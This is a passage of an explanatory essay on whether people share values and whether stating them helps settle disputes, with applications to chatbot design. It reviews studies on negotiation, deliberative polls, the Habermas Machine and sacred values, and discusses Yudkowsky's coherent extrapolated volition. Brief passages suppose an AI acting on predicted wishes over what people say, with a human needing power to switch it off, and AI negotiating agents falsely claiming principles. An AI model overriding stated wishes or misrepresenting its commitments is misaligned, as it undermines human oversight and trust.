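- whether it picked up its own rubbish
- whether it picked up other agents' rubbish
- whether it cleared rubbish before picking apples
- whether it blocked, followed or crowded another agent
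- whether it finished the job the participant thought it should be doing
- whether it moved efficiently
- whether the other agent had done the same thing to it first

One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set of features. On average, two participants shared 36% of the features that either of them used. For comparison, two people who each used four features and had two in common would share 33%.

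After correcting for chance, participants' agreement on the labels for the 50 scenarios was 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement. If people had called half of the scenarios respectful, two participants would have given the same label about 67% of the time. The actual labels were less evenly split, so the raw agreement would be higher.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) argue in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that people's labels differ because they interpret respect in fundamentally different ways, not just because of noise. Their main evidence is that a small neural network trained on everyone's labels scored 48% on new scenarios, where guessing would score 50%. Networks each trained on one person's labels averaged 59%.

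This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants agreed more than chance would predict, so a model that had learned the majority's view should have done better than guessing. Its failure must partly reflect how hard it was to learn from so few scenarios, since pooling the data added labels but no new scenarios. No participant labelled a scenario twice, so the study can't separate disagreement between participants from inconsistency in each person's answers, which was common in the earlier study of Reddit dilemmas.

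At least five participants also said the chatbot's suggestions had made them reconsider or refine what they meant by respect. Their answers were therefore not just definitions they already had, and some of the 12 features may have come from the chatbot. The study also shows that someone can use a word like "respectful" confidently before working out what it covers.

In a second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should spare, and their agreement was somewhat higher, at 0.46. Eight of the nine wanted to minimise deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic law. Nine people are too few for a reliable comparison, but the result suggests that a question about what to do doesn't necessarily divide people more than a question about what counts as respectful.

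### The examples people think of

When people hear the name of a value, they may think of different examples of it. Psychologists call the concrete behaviour or situation a person has in mind a value instantiation. Hanel and colleagues collected examples from 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales. They chose 23 of Schwartz's narrower values that they expected people to interpret in varied ways. For each of four values, each participant described situations in which it mattered, so about 35 people in each country answered for each value.

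People in the same country rarely gave the same examples of a value. Only 11 of the 23 values had an example that at least half of the Brazilian or British participants mentioned, and none had one that half of the Indian participants mentioned. One of the 11 was a varied life, which 20 of 37 British participants associated with doing different things at work. Hanel and colleagues suggest that people seldom discuss their values, and so have little chance to develop a shared understanding of them.

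Only two examples differed between countries by at least 50 percentage points. 62% of Brazilians and 3% of Indians thought of putting rubbish in a bin as a way to protect the environment, and 57% of the British and 6% of Indians thought of art as an example of creativity. Both differences involve the Indian sample, whose answers were the hardest to interpret, partly because many participants had limited English. Other differences followed local conditions. Some Indians mentioned caste when describing equality, and some Brazilians mentioned electric fences when describing family security.

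A follow-up study with 677 students in Brazil and the UK tested whether people recognise examples they would not have thought of themselves. Participants saw a behaviour, such as saving water, and picked the value it best promoted from a list of six. A behaviour counted as a match when participants chose the expected value significantly more often than any other. In Brazil, 94 of 138 behaviours matched, and in the UK, 110 of 137 did; 86 matched in both countries. British participants linked saving water to the environment even though few had given that example in the first study.

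A few behaviours meant different things in the two countries. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" represented self-discipline to 84% of Brazilians and freedom to 83% of the British. But for most behaviours, the two groups understood the values in much the same way and differed mainly in what came to mind first.

This supports the idea that people share values, because two people with different examples in mind can often see the point of each other's once someone spells them out. But people can recognise an example of a value without supporting it, and most of the behaviours in the study, such as recycling or returning money, were uncontroversial. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research on equality in Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most other European countries, people who cared more about equality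 in the abstract also tended to care more about equality between men and women, whereas in Turkey they tended to care slightly less.

### Values people have never had to defend

People might have little to say about their values because they have never needed to explain them. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are truisms, beliefs that most people share and hardly anyone questions. If so, people should have few arguments ready to support their values, and those values should be easy to change.

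In the first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed those values. In the second, this happened only when the researchers had not supplied supporting arguments, which suggests that the cause was a lack of reasons and not merely the act of thinking. In a third, the effect appeared in people with a range of dispositions. Among those who tend to adapt their behaviour to their audience, the new ratings of the values also predicted related attitudes less well than the old ones had.

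So asking an interviewee "why?" may change the value the interviewer is trying to record, and for some people the first, unexamined answer may be the better guide to what they think. These experiments show that people can rate a value highly with little reasoning behind the rating. They don't show that asking for reasons destroys agreement, because people's values could also move closer together.

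Having reasons for a value has benefits, too. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, a 2001 follow-up, found that people who thought about their reasons for valuing equality later treated members of different groups more equally than people who had only been reminded of equality. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some participants build a defence of equality before reading a message attacking it. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had prepared no defence.

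Examples also affect whether people act on a value. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments in which participants shared out points between groups. Those who had first considered a typical case of inequality shared the points more equally than those who had considered an unusual case or had only thought about equality in general. Hanel and colleagues give discrimination against left-handed people as an example of an unusual case. Most people would call it unfair, but considering it seems less likely than a typical case to make them apply the value in their next decision.

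### What detail costs

A developer who wants broad support has a reason to keep principles abstract, and one who wants predictable behaviour has a reason to make them specific. Truthfulness again provides an example, here at three levels of detail:

| Instruction | Who might object | What it settles about the vaccine question |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell the truth." | Almost nobody | The chatbot must not lie |
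| "On factual questions, report the consensus of experts and cite it." | People who distrust experts, or want all sides to have equal weight | The chatbot must report what health authorities say, but may choose how much space to give to doubts |
| "Say that approved COVID vaccines are safe for most people, name the known serious side effects, and do not present claims of mass harm as an open question." | The same people, and some who trust experts but want users to see the opposing claims and judge for themselves | Most of the reply |

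The first instruction applies to every conversation but gives little guidance in any of them. The third determines most of one reply, but a developer would need thousands like it to cover other subjects.

Each added detail gives people something new to reject. Suppose an instruction has four details, each acceptable to 80% of the public. If the same 20% object to all four, the whole instruction still has 80% support. If people's objections to the four details are unrelated, support falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If a different 20% object to each one, only 20% accept the whole instruction. A survey that reports 80% support for each detail separately can't distinguish these cases.

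Adding detail doesn't always reduce support. An exception can win people back, as with the rule that an AI should avoid sounding human unless the user asks it to. Concrete cases can also be less divisive than principles. The American left and right agreed far more about specific wrongs, such as leaving a dog out in the rain, than about abstract moral statements. Detail is most likely to divide people when it makes them take a side on something they already dispute, such as vaccines or the role of women.

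Some formats are meant to avoid the trade-off between specificity and agreement. Values cards, for example, are more specific than single words because they list what to pay attention to, without prescribing a reply. But when people write detailed criteria for particular prompts, as they did for OpenAI's CoVal dataset, some of the criteria conflict.

### Agreeing without saying why

People have long argued for leaving some things unsaid. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, asked thinkers from many traditions about the philosophical basis of human rights. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to their answers, told a story about a meeting where someone was surprised that fierce ideological opponents had agreed on a list of rights. The opponents replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

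Maritain did not consider this a failure. He thought that people with opposed beliefs could agree on practical conclusions, but that it was hopeless to expect them to share a justification. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed the following year with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later described a similar pattern in courts and everyday politics, which he called incompletely theorized agreement. Two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one because it could be useful to humans and the other because nature has value of its own. They can support the same law without agreeing on whose reason is right. Sunstein thought this suited judges, who have limited time and must work with colleagues who hold different theories. It also lets people lose a case without hearing that their deepest beliefs are wrong.

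Rawls's overlapping consensus requires citizens to accept the shared principles as morally right, though their reasons may differ. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break it. An overlapping consensus should survive a change in the balance of power, because nobody accepted it merely out of weakness.

The experiments on truisms give this approach some support. If people change their values when they search for reasons, a public debate about why truth matters could unsettle an agreement that was working well. But the same research shows that people are easier to argue out of a value they have never defended, so it is risky to rely on an agreement nobody has examined. Rawls's version is safer in this respect because citizens do have reasons for agreeing, though different ones.

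These arguments mainly support silence about the reasons for a principle, rather than about what it requires. Supporters of the endangered species can disagree about why it matters and still write a law that names the species and bans hunting it. Sunstein also recognised the opposite pattern, in which people writing a constitution agree on a phrase such as "freedom of speech" and leave its meaning for later. "Be truthful" is so popular because it, too, leaves open what it requires.

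### Who chooses the meaning

If people agree on a principle but leave its meaning for later, someone else will choose that meaning. For a constitution, this is usually a court, which hears both sides, publishes its reasons and can correct itself in later cases. For a chatbot, it is the developer, along with the people who rate its answers and the model itself.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make this objection to the slogan that AI should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They call these words "empty signifiers" that companies fill with their own meaning, and argue that by defining truth for users around the world, AI companies exercise power without accountability. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model, for example, it asked raters to consider all three qualities, but their judgments became a single score, which hid any choice about how much honesty to trade for helpfulness.

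"Honest" rules out a chatbot that invents sources, whichever definition of truth a person prefers, and respondents in PRISM often asked for chatbots that don't do this. The objection that such words are empty therefore goes too far, but it is hard to answer when the choice is between reasonable meanings. A company that follows expert consensus and one that gives every side equal weight could both say that the public had asked for truthfulness. Wide support for the word would not show that the public wanted either policy.

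The same thing happens with much older words. The Universal Declaration begins by affirming human dignity, but Hanel and colleagues cite legal research finding that the meaning of dignity differs between countries and has changed within them over time. Governments and courts have argued about those interpretations in public, whereas a chatbot may apply one company's interpretation in millions of private conversations before anyone outside the company notices that there was a choice.

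A developer could avoid part of the problem by following Sunstein and seeking agreement on particular cases. It could publish the answers it wants its model to give to hard questions and ask the public whether they are acceptable, letting people support them for their own reasons. People would then know what they were agreeing to, which they don't when a company asks them only about truthfulness.

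Agreement on specific cases is less useful for questions that nobody anticipated, because people who agreed for different reasons may disagree about the next case. Suppose two people want a chatbot to avoid sounding human, one because it might deceive users and the other because it might replace users' friends. A companion app that constantly reminds its users that it is a machine would satisfy the first person but still worry the second. The model has to respond to those users, so the developer must either decide which reason it should act on or leave the model to infer one.

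## Does making values explicit help settle disagreements?

People who discover that they share a value still have to decide what to do. Two neighbours who both want clean air and cheap electricity may argue for years about a wind farm. Stating their values could help them find a deal or could turn a practical argument into a moral one, depending largely on what they disagree about.

### Four kinds of dispute

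Suppose a region has to choose between coal, gas and wind power. In an example from List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner still and costs the most. People can disagree about such a choice in at least four ways:

| Kind of dispute | Example | What could settle it |
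|---|---|---|
| Facts | How much would wind power raise bills? | Evidence from a source both sides trust |
| Context | One person has a windy coast in mind, the other a sheltered inland town | Different rules for different places |
| Priorities | Both want clean air and low bills, but one cares more about the air | A trade, a compromise or a vote |
| Ultimate ends | Does a wild valley matter even if nobody ever visits it? | An argument that changes someone's mind, or a procedure both sides accept |

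Stating values can show people that they disagree only about facts. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, observes that both sides of the American argument over guns want fewer murders, suicides and mass shootings. They could argue about which laws would achieve this, but they would still have to agree on whose evidence to trust. Some gun owners also think they have a right to a weapon whatever its effect on the number of deaths. Better statistics alone won't settle their dispute with supporters of gun control, because it is partly about priorities or ends.

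Disputes about when a value applies are the easiest to settle by making values explicit, because each person can keep their value and apply it where it fits. The moral graph shows where a value fits by linking it to a particular situation.

Most real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values, and people may disagree about which kind they are having. Some people regard it as a fact that a fetus is a person, while others think this is a moral question that no fact can answer. Asking people for their reasons can at least separate the factual claims from the moral ones. Edelman and colleagues imagine one person who defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another who would limit harmful speech because dignity and safety take precedence. The first person relies partly on a factual claim that researchers could test, but they could not test the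 second person's claim about priorities.

### Trading across issues

When two sides have different priorities, both can sometimes do well by trading. Suppose a region has to decide how clean its new power plant will be and who will pay for it. One side puts 80 of its 100 points on cleanliness and 20 on who pays, and the other side does the reverse. If they compromise on both issues, with a moderately clean plant and equal shares of the bill, each side gets half of 80 plus half of 20, or 50 points. If the first side gets its clean plant and pays for it, each side gets 80.

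The same calculation works for any priorities. Say the first side puts a of its 100 points on X and the second puts b. If the first side gets its way on X and the second on Y, they receive a and 100 − b points, which add up to 100 + (a − b). Splitting both issues always gives a total of 100. The gain from trading is therefore a − b, the difference between their priorities, so two sides with identical priorities gain nothing. For this kind of deal, the two sides need to know each other's values accurately, which is different from sharing them.

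Negotiators often lack this knowledge. Thompson and Hastie, in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people begin a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. This resembles the perception gap between political parties, and it can leave both sides worse off even when they want the same thing. For example, both might want construction to start early, but if each assumes the other wants a delay, they may settle on a date in the middle that neither likes. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on such agreements and found them pervasive.

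However, telling the other side what you want can get you a worse deal. Suppose a mediator asks both sides how many points they give each issue and looks for a deal that gives them equal totals. The second side answers honestly. The first side has guessed the second's priorities and falsely reports 50 points on each issue. Giving the first side X and the second side Y now looks unfair, at 50 points to 80, so the mediator also gives the first side about 23% of what it wants on Y. Both sides then appear to get 62 points. By its true priorities, the first side gets 85 (80 plus 23% of 20), while the honest side falls from 80 to 62. People who expect this will be reluctant to reveal their priorities unless they trust the other side or the mediator can check both sides' answers.

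Negotiation experiments also tend to use interests that are easy to trade. Researchers typically give each participant a table showing how many points each outcome is worth. Someone who has just learned that an early start is worth 40 points has no reason to feel insulted by an offer to trade it for something else, but people may take offence at an offer to trade a value they have held since childhood.

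### Agreeing on what the choice is about

Groups can fail to reach a stable decision even when every member has clear priorities. Suppose three voters rank the region's options like this:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Ben | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Cleo | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Ana and Cleo prefer coal to gas, Ana and Ben prefer gas to wind, and Ben and Cleo prefer wind to coal, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever decides the order of the votes chooses the result.

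The cycle disappears if everyone judges the options along one line. Here the line runs from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, with coal at the first end, gas in the middle and wind at the other end. A voter's ranking is single-peaked on this line if the voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Ana's and Ben's rankings are single-peaked, but Cleo's is not, because she ranks gas last even though it lies between her first and second choices.

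Now suppose that Cleo comes to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and clean air. She still puts wind first, but gas now comes second because it is cleaner than coal. Ben and Cleo then vote for gas over coal, and Ana and Ben vote for gas over wind, so the group has a stable winner even though all three voters keep their original favourites. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked rankings, this winner is always the favourite of the voter in the middle of the line, so it is easy to present as a compromise.

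List and colleagues call agreement about the line "meta-agreement", because people can agree on what the choice is about and still disagree about what to choose. They used nine Deliberative Polls to test whether discussion produces single-peaked rankings. In each poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in moderated small groups and question sessions with experts, then answers the survey again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity policy in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

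For each issue, the researchers found the line on which the largest share of rankings were single-peaked, and recorded that share. Ana, Ben and Cleo start at two-thirds, the lowest possible share with three options and no ties. With four options, the lowest is one-third.

| Type of issue | Number of issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little discussed before the event | 7 | 49% | +14 points |
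| Moderately familiar | 3 | 31% | +12 points |
| Much discussed before the event | 3 | 75% | −1 point |

The moderately familiar issues come closest to testing values, because participants ranked goals for electricity companies, such as low cost and environmental quality, rather than policies. These rankings also became more orderly over the weekend.

List and colleagues found, however, that the chance of two random participants having the same first choice fell by about five percentage points on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues. They conclude that people who came to disagree more about the answer also tended to agree more about what was at issue.

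The lack of progress on much-discussed issues matters most for a developer, since those include the disputes that divide the public. List and colleagues had predicted it because they expected everyday conversation to have already put people's views in order. Their figures give this explanation little support. The 75% looks high partly because those issues had only three options, so the share could not fall much below 67%. Measured from the lowest possible share, the much-discussed issues started about 25% of the way to perfect order, and the little-discussed ones about 23%. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, but only the little-discussed issues did. The much-discussed group had only three issues, so this could be chance. Within that group, order rose by 8 points among participants who knew more by the end and fell by 11 points among those who knew less.

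Finding a common line can also hide an important reason for someone's ranking. Cleo may have ranked gas last because the region would have to import it from a hostile country. If a moderator persuades everyone that the choice is about cost and clean air, the cycle disappears, but the group no longer considers her concern about imports. Asking her to state her values before anyone draws the line would reduce this risk, though the cycle might then remain.

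### Drafting a common statement

A mediator can also write down what a group agrees on and let its members correct the draft. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system to do this and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would agree if they could discuss matters under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

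The participants, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to one another directly. For each question, the process went as follows:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
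4. Participants ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produced revised statements in the same way, and participants ranked those.

In 75 of the groups, the researchers also trained one member as a mediator and offered a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the stage in which people criticise a draft and the mediator revises it. The result therefore shows that the machine could summarise a group's opinions better than a briefly trained volunteer, but not how it would compare with an experienced mediator who could talk to everyone.

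The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

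Participants in a comparison group rated one another's written opinions without seeing a common statement, and they remained as divided as before. But rating opinions is a poor substitute for discussing them, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than ordinary discussion. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from having a person or machine draft a common statement.

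Participants may sometimes have agreed more about the statement than about the issue, since a person can endorse a fair summary that says the group is split. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may sometimes be endorsing a "settled disagreement". When asked directly, participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%. The researchers surveyed people's views just before and just after each session, so the results don't show how long the changes last.

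A further test used a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and on five there was some evidence that views in different groups shifted in the same direction. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, one of the most familiar disputes, did not change. In the Deliberative Polls, too, one of the most familiar disputes was among the hardest to shift.

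### Minorities and delegates

Tessler and colleagues tested whether their system for finding agreement simply sided with the majority by estimating how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so criticising the draft gave minorities more influence.

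*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that this is no guarantee for any particular group, because the machine chooses statements by a majoritarian voting rule. A statement that three members slightly prefer can win even if the other two find it unacceptable, whereas bridging would favour one that all five could accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, says designers can change the voting rule, including to give minorities more weight. It also warns that the model may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would in effect miscount their votes.

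*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by a critic, Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On this reading of Habermas, discussion should not be steered towards agreement as its purpose. The criticism applies most strongly when a group has a real conflict to work through and a consensus statement would let it stop before doing so. It has less force when the group must decide by a near deadline.

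*Habermolt* (2026) describes a newer system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them time. According to the paper, AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Using representatives could let far more people take part, but it might lose one of the main benefits of deliberation. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the rest of their group. People whose representatives do the reading may get an agreement without moving any closer to the other side.

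Edelman and colleagues (December 2025) propose that AI agents could negotiate using explicit values. Each agent would commit to values that cover both the outcomes it wants and the norms it will follow, so other agents could trust it in situations that a contract does not mention. The agents could then search more widely for deals that serve everyone's values, and judge an agreement by whether they can justify it to each party as well as by what they gain.

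This is a proposal for research, and Edelman and colleagues report no test of it. One of their open questions is how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to be principled. The side that lied about its 80 points raised the same problem, which could be worse for values than for points because an agent can claim that a principle forbids it to compromise.

### Offers that backfire

Some values are hard to trade because people regard the trade itself as wrong. Psychologists call these sacred values, whether or not they are religious. Sloman describes them as absolute rules about what to do, which save people from weighing one thing against another. A person who never eats meat, for example, doesn't need to consider the price of a steak. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies how people react when someone puts a price on such a value, calls the exchange a taboo trade-off.

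The anthropologist Scott Atran studied financial and symbolic offers in violent conflicts. According to Sloman, offering Palestinians and Jews money to cooperate with the other side made both groups more disgusted, more outraged and more willing to use violence. Symbolic gestures had the opposite effect. When one side apologised or recognised the other's sacred value, the other became more willing to consider its demands.

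This is a serious problem for trading across issues. In the power plant example, adding money to an offer can only make it better, but when a sacred value is at stake, money makes the offer worse because accepting it would mean that the value had a price. An explicit list of values could still help the negotiator see which things not to bid for and which to acknowledge.

People can treat fairly ordinary matters in this way. The political scientist Timothy Ryan asked Americans whether they would raise taxes or cut benefits to keep Social Security, the public pension scheme, from running out of funds. Participants who saw the issue in more moral terms were more opposed to compromise and wanted to punish politicians who compromised. Few people with strong moral convictions would accept extra money to let the researchers donate to an opposing lobby group.

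Ryan's study can't show whether moral conviction makes people refuse to compromise, since stubborn people might describe their views as moral. An experiment by another political scientist, Morgan Marietta, is better evidence of cause. Students read arguments about issues such as gay marriage, gun ownership and the death penalty. Some arguments were absolute and ignored consequences, while others were entirely about consequences. Students who read the absolute arguments kept the same opinions but were more likely to say the issue was too important for ordinary democratic negotiation. So the way people state a value can make a dispute harder to settle even if nobody's position changes.

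Sloman concludes that people should discuss consequences where they can. This suits the argument over guns, where the two sides want many of the same outcomes, better than the one over abortion, where people disagree about whether ending a pregnancy itself counts as a harm. He also reports Atran's suggestion that negotiators can use the ambiguity of sacred values. "Equal opportunity" could mean hiring on merit or giving every child the same education, so a negotiator may find a reading that both sides can accept. But the agreement may last only until someone has to apply the phrase, and the same could happen with "truthfulness" in a chatbot's instructions.

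### Explaining how and explaining why

Asking people why they hold a position might make them more committed to it. Asking how the policy would work might instead make them notice what they don't know. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, compared the two. (Sloman was one of the researchers.)

In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained, step by step, how two of the policies would work. Their ratings of their understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had also rated their positions on the policies beforehand, the average distance from neutral, which could be at most 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

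In the second experiment, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their positions. Explaining made people more moderate, while listing reasons made no difference overall. In the third experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among people with the strongest views, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

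The effect on people's positions has not held up, so it doesn't give mediators a simple rule to discuss mechanisms before values. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Explaining a policy again made people less confident that they understood it, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. The entry for *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* in FORRT's replication database lists a second failed attempt, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. The replications were much larger than the original second experiment, so they deserve more weight. People can evidently discover that they don't understand a policy and still support it just as strongly, perhaps because their support never depended on how it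 works.

Evidence that listing reasons does harm is also mixed. Fernbach and colleagues found no overall effect, but Crawford and Ruscio found, as earlier research had, that justifying a belief strengthened it. In an experiment by the political scientist Jack Blumenau, some people wrote down as many reasons as they could before giving their view on a policy. This made little difference, according to PoliSciData's *Why Asking Voters to Explain Their Views Doesn't Change Much*. Asking for reasons probably has little effect on most people's positions, and where it does have an effect, it may strengthen them.

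A conversation might work better than a writing exercise, because someone else can ask about weak points in a person's reasoning. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans, who met in groups of three to discuss one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. For seven minutes beforehand, some people talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

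Groups prepared by the chatbot had better discussions, in which members gave fuller reasons and tried harder to find agreement. About 62% of these groups scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. That last result is weak because it was one of many exploratory comparisons and only just reached statistical significance. The language model that ran the chatbot also scored the quality of the discussions. The researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human judgments, but the chatbot could still have led people to write in a style that this model scores highly.

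Better discussion didn't change people's minds more. From start to finish, participants' views moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after watching the video. More of the chatbot group's change came before the discussion. At that point, the group also reported understanding their opponents' reasons better, but the difference between conditions was no longer significant after the discussion. Developers therefore have reason to expect that an interview about values will make a later argument more considerate, but not that it will bring the sides much closer.

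### Which disputes to open up

Making values explicit is most likely to help when people have misjudged one another, or when a decision can be divided and they care about different parts of it. They can then find a trade or a shared interest that they would otherwise have missed. It also has a good chance of helping with new issues, on which people have not yet taken sides. Many questions about chatbots are still like this. Few people have a long-standing commitment on how often a chatbot should ask for clarification, or whether it should sound human by default.

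The risk is greatest when one side holds a value as absolute and is asked to name a price for it or defend itself in public. Each side can then learn, correctly, that the other will never accept what it wants. Knowing this may stop them from wasting years on the wrong sort of offer, but it won't settle the dispute and may make people less willing to let a vote settle it.

The chatbot's reply to the Christian girl raises both sorts of question. People with opposite views on abortion could probably compromise on its tone, how soon it mentions trusted adults, and whether it asks about her faith. An interviewer could help by learning which of these matters most to each person. But whether the chatbot should tell her where the nearest clinic is involves sacred values. Someone who believes abortion is killing will not give way on the clinic in return for a kinder tone, and may be offended by the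 suggestion. A developer would do better to acknowledge that belief openly and decide the matter by a procedure both sides had accepted beforehand, such as a vote or a representative panel.

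## Would people's values converge if they knew more and reflected longer?

People who disagree about abortion today might agree if they had better information, reasoned without mistakes and had much longer to think. This claim is stronger than the claim that they already share values, and harder to test, because surveys and interviews record what people value now. It matters for AI because a very capable system might predict what people would want under those conditions and act on that instead of on what they say.

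### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. Someone who knows it is in box B would not help him much by giving him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the truth, and "extrapolation" for predicting that choice.

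Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone alive. An AI would predict what people would want if they:

- knew more
- thought faster and better
- were more like the people they wish they were
- had matured further in one another's company, instead of each alone

It would then act on the wishes that agree.

The third condition does more than correct factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

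Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one.

Where people's wishes differ, the AI should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. If their wishes are too chaotic to predict at all, it should stop safely instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of a machine that turns people into paperclips. Nearly everyone would want to stop it, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings.

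Abortion is harder than either case because the AI can't stay neutral by leaving it alone. If it does nothing, the decision stays with each woman or each country. That satisfies people who think the decision belongs there, but not people who think abortion kills a person.

People's values could converge on something that many people today would find appalling. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80% might support a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. He calls this "a real possibility" and suggests that a trusted person might need to inspect the outcome first, with the power to switch the system off.

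### The argument from a shared design

One reason to expect convergence is that human minds are built alike. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) explains the biology. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes that work together. If it needs six, and each is independently present in 10% of people, the chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A gene that helps only alongside the other five would therefore almost never help its owner, so natural selection could not spread it.

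Complex adaptations must develop one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before others come to depend on it. Yudkowsky concludes that everyone has much the same mental machinery, apart from possible differences between the sexes. People can differ in details, like the smoothness of a bird's feathers, but not in whether they have a complex part, like its wings. As evidence, he says people in every known culture feel joy, anger and fear and show them with the same facial expressions. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, by the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, uses the same reasoning to explain how people can be genetically unique and still share a human nature.

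Readers of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the biology is less strict than this. If a gene depends on another that only 20% of people have, its advantage is a fifth as large, but it can still spread. Some genes help their carriers only while they are rare, so selection can preserve several types of personality. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) bases its challenge on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving Africa, but dispute part of the case for a single unchanged human mind.

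Even if all humans do share the same biological machinery, they need not share the same values. Children everywhere are born able to learn a language, but they grow up speaking different ones. Another reader argued similarly that whatever all humans have in common cannot settle a moral dispute between two of them, since both already have it.

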